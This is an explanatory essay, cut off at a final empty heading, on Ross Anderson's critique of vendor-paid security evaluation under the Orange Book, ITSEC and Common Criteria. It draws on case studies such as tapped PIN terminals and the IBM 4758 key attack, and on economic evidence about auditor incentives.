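# Who pays the evaluator? Ross Anderson's critique of vendor-funded security assurance

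## How security evaluation passed from the buyer to the vendor

In a security evaluation, specialists examine an information technology product to find out whether its protections work. The specialists usually come from outside the company that made the product. Governments and banks are among the keenest buyers of products that have passed an evaluation. For most of the history of security evaluation, vendors have paid to have their own products evaluated.

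Ross Anderson was professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge and wrote *Security Engineering*, a leading textbook in the field. He also helped found security economics, the study of how bad incentives, as well as technical flaws, leave systems insecure. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that evaluation goes wrong when a product's vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, because the vendor wants an easy pass and somebody else bears the loss if the product fails.

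Assurance means grounds for believing that a system will not fail in a particular way. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of the textbook's third edition, Anderson treats it as an estimate of likelihood, which can draw on how the developers work, on technical tests, and on records of bugs, breaches and insurance claims. Evaluation is collecting and judging the evidence that a product meets a stated security target. Certification is the formal approval that an official body issues based on an evaluation report. The relying party is whoever depends on the result and suffers if it is wrong. This may be the buyer, such as a ministry that keeps secrets on an evaluated computer, or someone else, such as a shopper who types a PIN into a card terminal that a bank approved.

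### Why buyers want an evaluation

Most buyers cannot judge the security of a product for themselves. Anderson explained the consequences with an example based on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". Suppose 200 used cars are for sale in a town. Half are good and worth $3,000 each, and half give constant trouble and are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers know only that half the cars are good, so they start by offering the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price because they would lose $1,000. Buyers notice that only bad cars are still on offer, and the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, even though each is worth $3,000 to a buyer who could be sure it was good.

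Security products fit this pattern well. A customer can compare the price and speed of two firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) but can seldom tell which one would stop a capable attacker. A vendor that spends more on careful engineering therefore has trouble earning the money back. Anderson remarks in *Assurance and Sustainability* that if customers go by brand name alone, the vendor might as well buy advertising as hire security engineers. He thinks that the largest technology companies may have enough specialists to assess a professional product, but that banks do not.

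An expert inspection can repair such a market if buyers have reason to trust the inspector. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria mention the "approved used car" schemes, in which car companies inspect second-hand cars and then guarantee them. An older example comes from fire safety, where American insurers, who pay out when buildings burn, set up the testing laboratory that became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894. Both the car company and the insurer stand to lose money if the inspection is poor, though Anderson adds that insurance laboratories in practice get much of their income from testing fees.

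### From the Ware Report to the Common Criteria

Computer security evaluation began with a buyer, the US Department of Defense. In the late 1960s the department was acquiring computers that many people could use at once from distant terminals, and it wanted to process classified information on them. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation began studying how to secure such systems in 1967. Its 1970 report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, is known as the Ware Report.

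The task force had a short rule on who should do the testing. Technical experts "acting for the Responsible Authority" were to inspect and test any computer that handled classified information. The Responsible Authority was the head of the department or agency answerable for the proper running of the system, and this official was to decide how long the tests should last and how far they should go. (The task force called the whole process of testing "certification"; in later schemes the word covers only the official approval at the end.)

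The Defense Science Board task force allowed agencies to use outside experts and thought an external group should carry out some of the tests, a few of them unannounced where the information was sensitive enough. For approval of a system's design, it recommended a team separate from the agency that would use the system and from the people who designed or maintained it. Ware's covering memorandum also suggested a testing body that a contractor would staff and run. Commercial testers were therefore acceptable in 1970, so long as they worked for the government. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that the rule presumes a single department or agency responsible for the system. That suited classified information, for which the National Security Agency (NSA) has overall responsibility in the United States.

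The rule took more than a decade to become a working programme. During the 1970s the Defense Department paid research contractors to build secure systems. Lipner (2015), who took part in these events, recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that late in the decade officials decided instead to test the products that computer companies were already selling. They opened a centre inside the NSA to do this in 1981, and in August 1983 published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book.

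The Orange Book sorted products into classes. C1, near the bottom, required little more than a mechanism controlling which user could open which file, and A1, at the top, required formal verification, or mathematical proof about the design. The class determined the range of classification levels one machine could handle. A computer in class B3 could process information from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret.

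Anderson and Fuloria write that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process. The NSA then assigned evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres, and a successful product joined an official list. Taxpayers paid for the evaluators, but vendors had to hire people to write the design documents the evaluators demanded. An evaluation often took two or three years, so the products on the list lagged behind the market. Anderson dates Orange Book evaluations to 1985–2000. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 total 76 evaluations, counting new versions of the same product separately.

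In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson describes these incentives as those of a collective relying party, much like the insurers' laboratory. A single agency tested the machines for the government, which would run them and lose its secrets if they failed.

Only American vendors could submit products for evaluation, according to Lipner, and other countries responded with schemes of their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom harmonised theirs in the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria*, or ITSEC. Anderson thought the Europeans wanted to help their defence contractors compete with American suppliers. Under ITSEC, the vendor replaced the buyer as the party that commissioned the evaluation.

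The British government announced its security evaluation scheme in December 1989 and brought it into effect in July 1990. Under the rules in the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Description of the Scheme* (2000), a "sponsor" requested the evaluation and received the reports. A licensed laboratory, called a CLEF (commercial licensed evaluation facility), examined the product. A Certification Body within CESG, the government's communications security agency, monitored the laboratory's work and issued the certificate.

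For a product on general sale, the sponsor of the evaluation was usually the company selling it, but a ministry buying a system could still commission the evaluation itself, much as Ware's task force had intended. Officials left the supply of laboratories largely to market forces and did not normally concern themselves with a sponsor's motives if it was acting in good faith. Anderson and Fuloria note that under the ITSEC model, government laboratories kept only the highest levels of evaluation.

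By the early 1990s a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. Military budgets were also shrinking after the Cold War, and the authorities hoped that a scheme reaching beyond defence would bring in more products and lower the cost of evaluation. The United States, Canada and the four ITSEC countries took part in writing a joint standard, the Common Criteria, according to the British brochure *Common Criteria Certification*. They did most of the work in 1994 and 1995. They followed ITSEC on who commissions an evaluation, so vendors pay commercial laboratories at all but the highest levels.

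An arrangement for recognising certificates across borders followed. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme dates it to October 1998, while Lipner says the Common Criteria was signed in 1999. A vendor could now use a certificate from one member country to sell in the others, at least for the lower four of the seven levels of rigour. The arrangement had 22 members by early 2006. The United Kingdom withdrew in 2019.

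The scope of evaluation also grew. The Orange Book had dealt only with leaks of classified information, but under the Common Criteria almost any kind of product could have its own list of threats. People have written such lists for smartcards, voting machines and the transponders that record when a household's waste bin was last emptied.

### One Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

In 2006, a company that wanted to sell American government agencies a firewall for national security systems needed a certificate. Since July 2002, federal policy had required evaluated products on these systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence work. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, describes the procedure. Combined with Anderson's account of the standard, it gives the following division of labour.

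| Step | Who chooses | Who pays | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection profile (optional) | Its author: an agency, a company or an industry group | The author | The national authority, if the author seeks approval |
| Security target | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, as author |
| Assurance level | The vendor, or the author of the profile | The vendor, in the price of the evaluation | No separate signature |
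| Laboratory evaluation | The vendor, from a list of accredited laboratories | The vendor, at a negotiated price | The laboratory, on its report |
| Certificate | The national authority | The government, in the United States in 2006 | The national authority |

A protection profile states which threats a class of product must resist and how thoroughly evaluators must check this. It runs to several dozen pages and follows a fixed format, listing threats, assumptions about the surroundings (for example, that administrators act properly) and security objectives, with tables matching each threat to the objectives that counter it. An agency that knows what it needs can write a profile for firewalls, which gives the buyer a say in the evaluation before any vendor is involved. But vendors can write profiles too, and the American scheme did not require a profile.

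It did require a security target. The firewall company writes this itself, adapting the profile to its own product or starting from scratch if there is no profile. The security target sets out the claims that the laboratory will test and describes the setting in which the firewall will operate. The thing tested is called the "target of evaluation", and it can be narrower than the product the customer buys. The UK ITSEC Scheme's *Certified Product List* warned purchasers that some security features of a certified product might not have been evaluated, and that the result might hold only for a restricted configuration.

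The security target also specifies an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which measures how rigorously the firewall is examined. A higher level does not mean that the firewall has more protections. EAL1 requires only functional testing, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. Commercial products commonly go no higher than EAL4, sometimes with a plus sign, meaning that the evaluators applied one or more requirements from a higher level. Of the 1,472 certified products that Anderson counted in 2020, 85 were certified at EAL6 or above.

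Next the company picks a laboratory. In 2006 it could choose from ten in the United States and negotiate the price, which varied with the laboratory and the assurance level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology accredited the laboratories and reviewed them every year, which was supposed to stop them from competing for vendors by being lenient. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the paperwork needed before testing could begin. The laboratory studies the documents, tests the firewall and reports any flaws. The company can repair a faulty feature or remove it from the evaluation, but the product can pass only once the features still under evaluation are free of the flaws found. The laboratory then issues its evaluation report.

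The government issues the certificate. In the United States, a validation body managed by the NSA reviewed the laboratory's results as they came in, wrote a validation report and issued the certificate. In 2006 the programme was paying for this review itself and wanted legislation that would let it charge a fee. A certificate confirms that the product met the claims in its security target. The federal committee that sets policy for national security systems cautioned that being on the list of validated products does not by itself make a product secure, and British officials told users that exploitable weaknesses might remain undiscovered.

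The agency that will depend on the firewall chooses it from the published list. The committee encouraged agencies to read the security target before buying, to check whether the vendor's claims suited the place where the product would run.

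## Anderson's argument against evaluators chosen and paid by vendors

The vendor of a certified firewall chooses the laboratory that evaluates it and agrees the laboratory's price before an agency buys the product. Anderson thought this arrangement was enough to make the result unreliable, and in 2001 he called it the "critical perverse incentive". He developed the argument over the next two decades, partly with colleagues, tracing the incentive's effects from the vendor's choice of laboratory to court cases in which fraud victims try to recover their money.

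### Why lenient laboratories win business

Every fault a laboratory finds costs the vendor money to repair and delays the sale. Anderson therefore expected vendors to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

Anderson and Fuloria compare this market with the one for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Several companies sell competing versions, and schools enter their pupils for the one they think easiest. Because the government regulates all the companies, universities don't want to treat one company's grades as worth less than another's. By 2007 the chief executive of one company had admitted that falling standards were a problem. Common Criteria certificates also have the same official standing whichever laboratory did the evaluation, so a vendor gains little from choosing a strict one.

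Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business, as the argument predicts. The evidence is thin, because their paper gives no names or figures and a laboratory that loses a contract may prefer to attribute the loss to its own rigour.

Officials relied on the threat of losing a licence to keep laboratories strict. But in the first edition of *Security Engineering* (2001), Anderson wrote that he could see no usable way for an outsider with solid evidence of incompetence, or even dishonesty, to get a laboratory struck off. He repeated the passage in the second edition's chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008). Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no withdrawn licence in 2012, and in the 2020 edition Anderson wrote that withdrawal "never happened". In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson suggest that agencies feared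 undermining confidence in the whole system and may also have been reluctant to drive evaluation work abroad.

A calculation shows how strong the threat would have to be. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose leniency brings a laboratory an extra $60,000 a year, and its licence is worth $2 million in future business. Let *p* be the chance that a lenient laboratory loses its licence in any one year. Leniency then costs the laboratory *p* × $2,000,000 a year on average, and the threat deters it only if

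*p* × $2,000,000 > $60,000, which means *p* > 3%.

The authority can act only if it discovers the leniency. If it discovers it in one year out of ten, it has to withdraw the licence in more than 30% of those cases to make leniency unprofitable. If laboratories believe that it will never withdraw a licence, *p* is zero and leniency is profitable however valuable the licence is.

The absence of withdrawals doesn't prove that laboratories were lenient, since the threat of withdrawal may have kept them strict. But if ten lenient laboratories each ran an independent 3% risk of withdrawal every year, the chance of a decade without any withdrawals would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A long record without withdrawals therefore suggests either that most laboratories behaved well or that the risk was too small to deter them. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the evaluations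 themselves.

### The certificate as a liability shield

In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson uses an example to explain why a bank may not insist on a strict laboratory when it buys a security product. Alice's company sells a product, such as a smartcard, to Bob's bank, and Charlie the certifier says it is secure. Dorothy, a customer of the bank, then defrauds another customer, Eve, and disappears. Eve goes to court to get her money back from the bank. Bob argues that the bank followed industry standards, so it wasn't negligent and owes her nothing, and Charlie's approval strengthens this defence.

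The certificate is therefore useful to Bob whether or not the product is secure. Alice works only as hard as she must to satisfy Charlie, and Charlie competes with other certifiers for her business. Eve bears the loss and has no say. Anderson adds that in real life the card brands set up their own standards scheme, PCI, to take over Charlie's role, and that the scheme protects banks more than merchants.

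If this is right, having Bob rather than Alice pay Charlie would not help Eve much, because Bob would also be content with an easy pass. A buyer that also bears the loss, as the US government did under the Orange Book, has good reason to pay for a strict evaluation.

Anderson had some evidence that liability changes how careful banks are. In a survey of cash machine fraud, he found that when a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. The comparison is only indirect evidence about evaluators, but it supports the assumption that Bob will take less care when Eve pays.

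A certificate might leave a user worse off than no evaluation. Anderson's 2001 example is a forged digital signature. If an unevaluated product generated it, the supposed signer could reasonably hope to persuade a court to release the full technical documentation to expert witnesses. The court might be much less ready to order this if the product had a Common Criteria certificate. Anderson cited no ruling in which a certificate had this effect.

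Later disputes support part of the worry. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks ask courts and adjudicators to rely on certification but often withhold the reports, so the customer's experts cannot look for gaps in the tests. Anderson suspected that the shield was why the Common Criteria appealed most to vendors whose products shift liability or help a buyer show due diligence.

But people sometimes refuse to carry the liability. Under European law, a signature made with a certified device was presumed valid. Anderson and Fuloria explain that the device's owner could therefore face unlimited claims over signatures that only appeared to come from it. They think this is partly why hardly anyone was using the devices by 2009.

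### PIN terminals sold as "Common Criteria evaluated"

Much of Anderson's evidence about bad evaluations comes from disputes he took part in. In 2001 he counted about half a dozen and said the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. He conceded in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that this might be because people called him in only when things went wrong. Cases gathered this way can show how an evaluation fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often evaluations fail.

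The best documented case concerns the terminals where British shoppers insert a bank card and type their PIN. British banks had chosen a cheap type of card that could not receive the PIN in encrypted form. Drimer and colleagues estimate that this saved perhaps $1 a card over 70 million accounts. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the data on the card's magnetic stripe. A criminal who tapped the connection between card and terminal could therefore record both, make a counterfeit stripe card and use it with the PIN at cash machines abroad and at some in Britain.

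Visa's rules for terminals offered manufacturers four alternatives. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost over $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing bug had to trigger detection, take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had its own protection profile, which required a terminal to resist any added tapping device. (Anderson and Fuloria place the $25,000 threshold in the protection profile, but Drimer and colleagues, who cite both documents, place it in Visa's rules.)

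Drimer and colleagues bought two popular models online for less than $20 each. The Ingenico i3300 had passed both evaluations and the Dione Xtreme had passed Visa's. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for extra cards. A fine sensor mesh protected the circuit board against drilling, but the designers had left one-millimetre holes in the board. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through one and reached the line that carried the card data and the PIN. The paperclip left no marks on the outside, and the compartment had room for a small recorder. They drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the Dione and inserted a needle.

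They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN. On a web page about the work, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* (2008), they estimated that recording and analysing the data took some experience in digital design and a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment, which is still far below $25,000.

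In November 2007 the researchers had sent a draft to the organisations involved. They requested the evaluation reports and asked whether the laboratories responsible would lose their licences. Ingenico did not answer the questions. Dunn (2008), Visa's senior vice president for fraud management, replied that Visa already knew everything in the paper about the security of the terminals, and doubted that the attacks were as easy as the BBC claimed. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It kept the terminals in service and refused to name the laboratory.

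GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the Common Criteria in the United Kingdom, said that the Ingenico terminal had never gone through certification. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it and APACS had approved it based on a secret report, so GCHQ had no oversight of the evaluation. GCHQ did not object to the phrase "Common Criteria evaluated" and would act only against a false claim that a product was "certified". It said that for products that did go through certification, official involvement in each evaluation countered any race to the bottom.

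GCHQ's distinction matters because nobody carried out an official review of the laboratory's work, so the case cannot show that such reviews fail. It does show that a laboratory could do poor work under the Common Criteria name without risking its licence, since no authority could discipline a laboratory it couldn't identify.

The case is weaker evidence about the effect of vendor payment. Drimer and colleagues list vendor-funded evaluations among the causes, but Anderson and Fuloria describe APACS, which represented the banks, as the sponsor. The banks wanted to keep their cheap cards and could blame customers for fraud, so they had reasons to accept a lenient evaluation. Drimer and colleagues also doubt that any compact, cheap terminal could have met the requirements. If so, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every product.

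### The French tachograph profile

A tachograph records how long the driver of a heavy vehicle has been driving, so that authorities can enforce limits on driving hours. In the late 1990s European governments were negotiating a change from paper tachographs to electronic ones with smartcards. In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, Anderson concluded that the proposed system would be extremely vulnerable to wholesale forgery of the cards. The British and German governments also objected to the French proposals, which they considered insecure and which would have favoured French suppliers.

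According to Anderson's later account, the French got round the opposition by writing a relaxed protection profile and sending it to a licensed laboratory in Britain. The laboratory, an army software company, took the work despite knowing nothing about smartcards. It was also unaware that the British government opposed the profile. Once it had approved the profile, British officials could either accept a standard they thought bad for road safety or attack the work of a laboratory that Britain had licensed. They accepted the standard. Eight years later, the electronic devices began to replace paper ones that Anderson considered more secure.

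This suggests why an authority may hesitate to punish a laboratory even when it dislikes the result. Withdrawing a licence casts doubt on the laboratory's other certificates and on the authority responsible for supervising it. But the story comes from Anderson, who had already criticised the design, and he does not name the laboratory or give its side.

In another of Anderson's cases, the pressure on the evaluator may have come from the government rather than a vendor. The British health service had agreed to encrypt traffic on its network, and GCHQ wanted it to use products with key escrow, which would let a third party recover the keys. Anderson says a Danish product without escrow cost £3,000 and worked in trials, while a British defence contractor charged £100,000 for an escrow product and delivered nothing usable. A licensed laboratory then evaluated the trials and reported the reverse.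 Anderson guessed that someone had told the laboratory what to write, or that its staff knew what GCHQ wanted to read. If he was right, the laboratory was trying to please the body that controlled licences. Giving such a body more power over laboratories might make them stricter with vendors, but it would also make them less independent of the government.

### Hostile review

Anderson's preferred alternative was to employ reviewers who want the product to fail. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, he calls reviews by people who want a system to pass "essentially useless" compared with the work of people seriously trying to break it. He says this is the basic reason evaluations are "fundamentally broken" when the vendor pays one of several competing evaluators.

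Anderson's main example of paying reviewers to find faults is NASA's programme for checking the software used in manned space flight. NASA hired contractors to search the code and paid them a bonus for every bug they found. The contractors were competitors of the company that had built the system, which gave them a second reason to look hard. IBM used internal rivalry, keeping two cryptography teams, one in New York and one in North Carolina, that tried to break each other's designs. Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA competed in the same way on nuclear command and control. Anderson also recommends bug bounties, in which a vendor pays outsiders who report flaws. In 2020, Apple was offering $1 million to anyone who could break into the core of the iPhone's operating system without the user clicking on anything.

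Anderson doesn't measure how many more flaws hostile reviewers find, and "essentially useless" is a strong claim to base on examples. The examples also complicate his complaint about who pays. IBM paid both of its teams and Apple pays people to attack its own products, but these reviewers gain by finding faults. A Common Criteria laboratory gets the same fee however many faults it finds, and may lose the next contract if it finds too many.

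Even hostile reviewers will miss most of the flaws in a very large product. Anderson imagines one with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A defender who tests for 100 million hours in a year finds about 100,000 of them. An attacker who tests for only 10,000 hours finds about ten, and the defender has a 10% chance of already knowing any given one of those.

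After the PIN terminal affair, Drimer and colleagues proposed adding bounties to official evaluation for equipment that the public has no choice but to rely on. Anyone who found a vulnerability would receive $10,000 if the product had passed at EAL3 and $100,000 if it had passed at EAL4. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay, rather than the vendors or the laboratories. A careless laboratory would then cost its licensing body money, giving that body a reason to discipline it.

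## The case for vendor-paid laboratories and the evidence on what goes wrong

In the United States, vendor-paid laboratories replaced slow government evaluations. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, the Defense Department had hoped that a security standard would enlarge the market for secure computers. But evaluated products were always obsolete, so the market stayed small and prices high. Murdoch and colleagues, including Anderson, accept that the government had "good economic reasons" for turning to commercial laboratories.

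When vendors pay, a government's budget for evaluators no longer limits how many products get evaluated. In a 2007 column, *The Common Criteria*, Jackson reports figures from Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company. Smith counted 129 products evaluated by national and international schemes in 2004 and 240 in 2006. But he also cited studies in which a typical Common Criteria evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000, and about half the vendors taking part since 2002 seemed to have dropped out.

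The scheme's officials knew it was unpopular. Audrey Dale, the NSA official who directed the American scheme, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that "defending the program is a full-time effort". She said the scheme was trying to find a compromise between the government's need for security and the vendors' need for money. One improvement let evaluators check only what had changed in a new release. Smith believed that evaluation did make products more secure and called the system "better than nothing". Dale and Smith were responding more to complaints about cost and delay than to Anderson's complaint about incentives.

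The response to concerns about incentives is that officials supervise the laboratories. Murdoch and colleagues describe a third safeguard besides the laboratory's licence and the government's decision on each certificate. The certification report is supposed to be public, so outsiders can look for gaps in the tests.

Anderson also concedes that supervision has worked. *Assurance and Sustainability* credits an informal cartel of European officials with keeping evaluations of smartcards and similar devices honest "for a while". The officials represented their countries' intelligence agencies on a committee called SOG-IS. Vendors paid for those evaluations too, so vendor payment does not rule out strict evaluation.

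Supervision was uneven, however. Anderson reports that people in the industry considered a German evaluation almost impossibly difficult and a Dutch one moderately hard, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories go easy on vendors. A German evaluation cost perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. He says nobody inside the system could say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, which may be why he names no sources. If he is right, vendor payment can't explain the differences, because vendors paid in all four countries. But countries recognised each other's certificates, so a vendor could avoid the strict countries.

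### Payment or choice of evaluator

Under "vendor pays", the vendor both supplies the money and picks the laboratory. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. He said people had observed this happening, but named no vendor. Vendors could not do this if someone else chose the laboratory, even if they still paid for the evaluation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in several industries, treats how auditors are selected and how they are paid as separate parts of auditor independence.

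The best experiment on the question concerns factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). High-polluting plants there had to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Gujarat already had safeguards resembling a laboratory licence. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

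The study covered 473 plants. A randomly selected half stayed under the old rules for two years, and the other half came under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, which was probably too little to cover the required measurements.
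- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

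The new rules made a false report of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

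This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what the auditor reports. It doesn't settle whether it matters more who pays the auditor or who chooses the auditor, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses together and say they cannot separate the effects. The auditors' higher pay may also have contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own.

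They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If an authority assigned the auditors but the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, auditors would still have reason to invent readings.

Copying the package for security products would be harder because their evaluations are harder to repeat reliably. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar figure. A laboratory may report no serious flaws in a firewall because there are none, but a second competent laboratory might also find different flaws. Repeat evaluations could still expose a laboratory that had skipped the work, but they would be a less exact basis for bonuses.

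### What the evaluation covers

An honest evaluator can still examine the wrong thing. The IBM 4758 was a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that banks use to store cryptographic keys. It was the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. In this American scheme for cryptographic equipment, vendors also choose and pay the laboratory. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh, a hard resin filling, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected the 4758 against attempts to open it.

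The evaluation did not cover the software that controlled what users could do with the device's keys, and that software had a serious flaw. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could exploit it. Single DES, an old cipher, uses 56-bit keys, which a computer can find by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities. Banks had moved to triple DES, which encrypts with the left half of a 112-bit key, decrypts with the right half and encrypts with the left half again. If the halves are identical, the first two steps cancel out and leave single DES, so new machines can work with old ones.

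The 4758 would release a 112-bit key only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key. But the software did not bind the two halves of a key together. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker has the device generate two 56-bit keys.
2. The attacker finds each of them by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. The attacker joins them as the left and right halves of a new 112-bit key, which the device accepts as strong.
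4. The device encrypts the bank's keys under the new key and releases them, and the attacker decrypts them.

Finding two short keys separately takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ attempts, whereas trying every 112-bit key would take 2¹¹².

This failure could have happened even if the laboratory was not lenient. A laboratory hired by the banks would presumably have passed the same hardware. Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers did not know the certificate excluded the software, and that IBM did little to tell them.

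Still, scope and incentives are connected, because under the Common Criteria the vendor also writes the security target. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of Windows NT, which passed in a configuration without disks that few customers would have wanted. But relying parties can get the scope wrong too. Underwriters' Laboratories grew out of the insurance industry, but Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written its standard for high-security locks. The standard tested how long a lock could resist picking but did not cover "bumping", in which a burglar taps a specially cut key in the lock to make the pins jump. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open this way.

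### Regulators that vendors cannot choose

Public agencies are responsible for evaluating medical devices and aircraft. American device makers cannot shop for a more lenient regulator than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but Anderson reports that the FDA's engineers have about half a day for each device and review the paperwork without handling the device. By comparison, he and his colleagues once had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

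Anderson gives the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. He shows two pumps with the same model name on which a nurse must press different keys to raise the dose. A longer review might not have caught this, because usability was outside the FDA's remit. Anderson had heard that this was a result of industry lobbying. The case shows that taking away the vendor's choice of evaluator is not enough, but it offers little evidence about the effects of who pays, because he doesn't say who funds the reviews.

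After Boeing became the only American maker of large aircraft in 1997, Anderson writes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to see its role as supporting the company and let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety evaluation and certification. Boeing later fitted the 737 Max with software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor, and did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Two crashes killed 346 people. As part of the remedy, the FAA took over Boeing's job of checking each plane after manufacture.

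Boeing, the vendor, was evaluating itself, so this case does not show how a well-funded, independent agency would perform. It does show that an agency can lose its independence without taking a fee from the vendor for each evaluation. It is also evidence against relying on liability alone, because the prospect of huge losses did not make Boeing careful enough. By March 2020 the company had lost $18.7 billion in sales and $60 billion in market value.

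### When competition raises standards

Anderson expected competition between laboratories to lower standards, but the economists Lerner and Tirole (2006) have a model in which it need not. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* considers an owner who has to convince users that a product or technology is worth adopting. The owner picks a certifier, which studies the product and gives an opinion, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier approves fewer products, but its approval persuades more users.

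Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a simple version. The product's value to users is

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*,

where *a* is the quality everyone can see, *b* is hidden quality that only the certifier discovers, and *c* is any concession the owner makes, such as charging no royalties. A value of zero means that users would do equally well without the product. The certifier approves if *U* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to it. A higher *α* means a friendlier certifier.

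Suppose, for illustration, that there are no concessions and *b* is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A lenient certifier approves anything with a value of at least −8, and a stricter one requires at least −4.

| Visible quality (*a*) | Certifier | Chance of approval | Average value to users if approved | Will users adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | Lenient | 60% | −2 | No |
| −6 | Stricter | 40% | 0 | Just |
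| −2 | Lenient | 80% | 0 | Just |

A lenient certifier is more likely to approve a weaker product, but its approval would be useless because users would discount it. The owner of the weaker product therefore has to choose a stricter certifier or make concessions, while the owner of a better product can use a lenient one.

Chiao and colleagues tested part of the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. The organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, as the model predicted. This supports the model's account of how owners choose, but the researchers did not measure whether certifiers' opinions were accurate, and they did not study security laboratories.

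The model depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is. Common Criteria buyers have little reason to find out, since every certificate has the same official standing and some agencies must buy certified products anyway. Anderson reads the model pessimistically and says that owners usually seek one undemanding certifier. He allows exceptions where a certifier gains from being strict. Campaign groups that certify products as sustainable care more about the outcome than the sellers do, and elite universities compete for reputation because employers pay more for their graduates. He also praises Bitsight, which rates firms' security by scanning their systems from outside. Insurers use its ratings, so it has reason to keep them better than a competitor's.

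A certificate that is too easy to get can be worse than useless. In 2006 Ben Edelman studied websites carrying the TRUSTe seal, a voluntary industry mark meant to show that a site was not malicious. Anderson and Fuloria report his finding that certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to be malicious, for example by trying to install spyware. The seal was cheap and its requirements were low, so it appealed to disreputable sites that needed to reassure visitors, while well-known brands did not bother. A certificate indicates quality only if it costs a good vendor less than a bad one. Strict testing achieves this because a bad vendor must repair its product before it can pass.

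### Attempts to repair the Common Criteria

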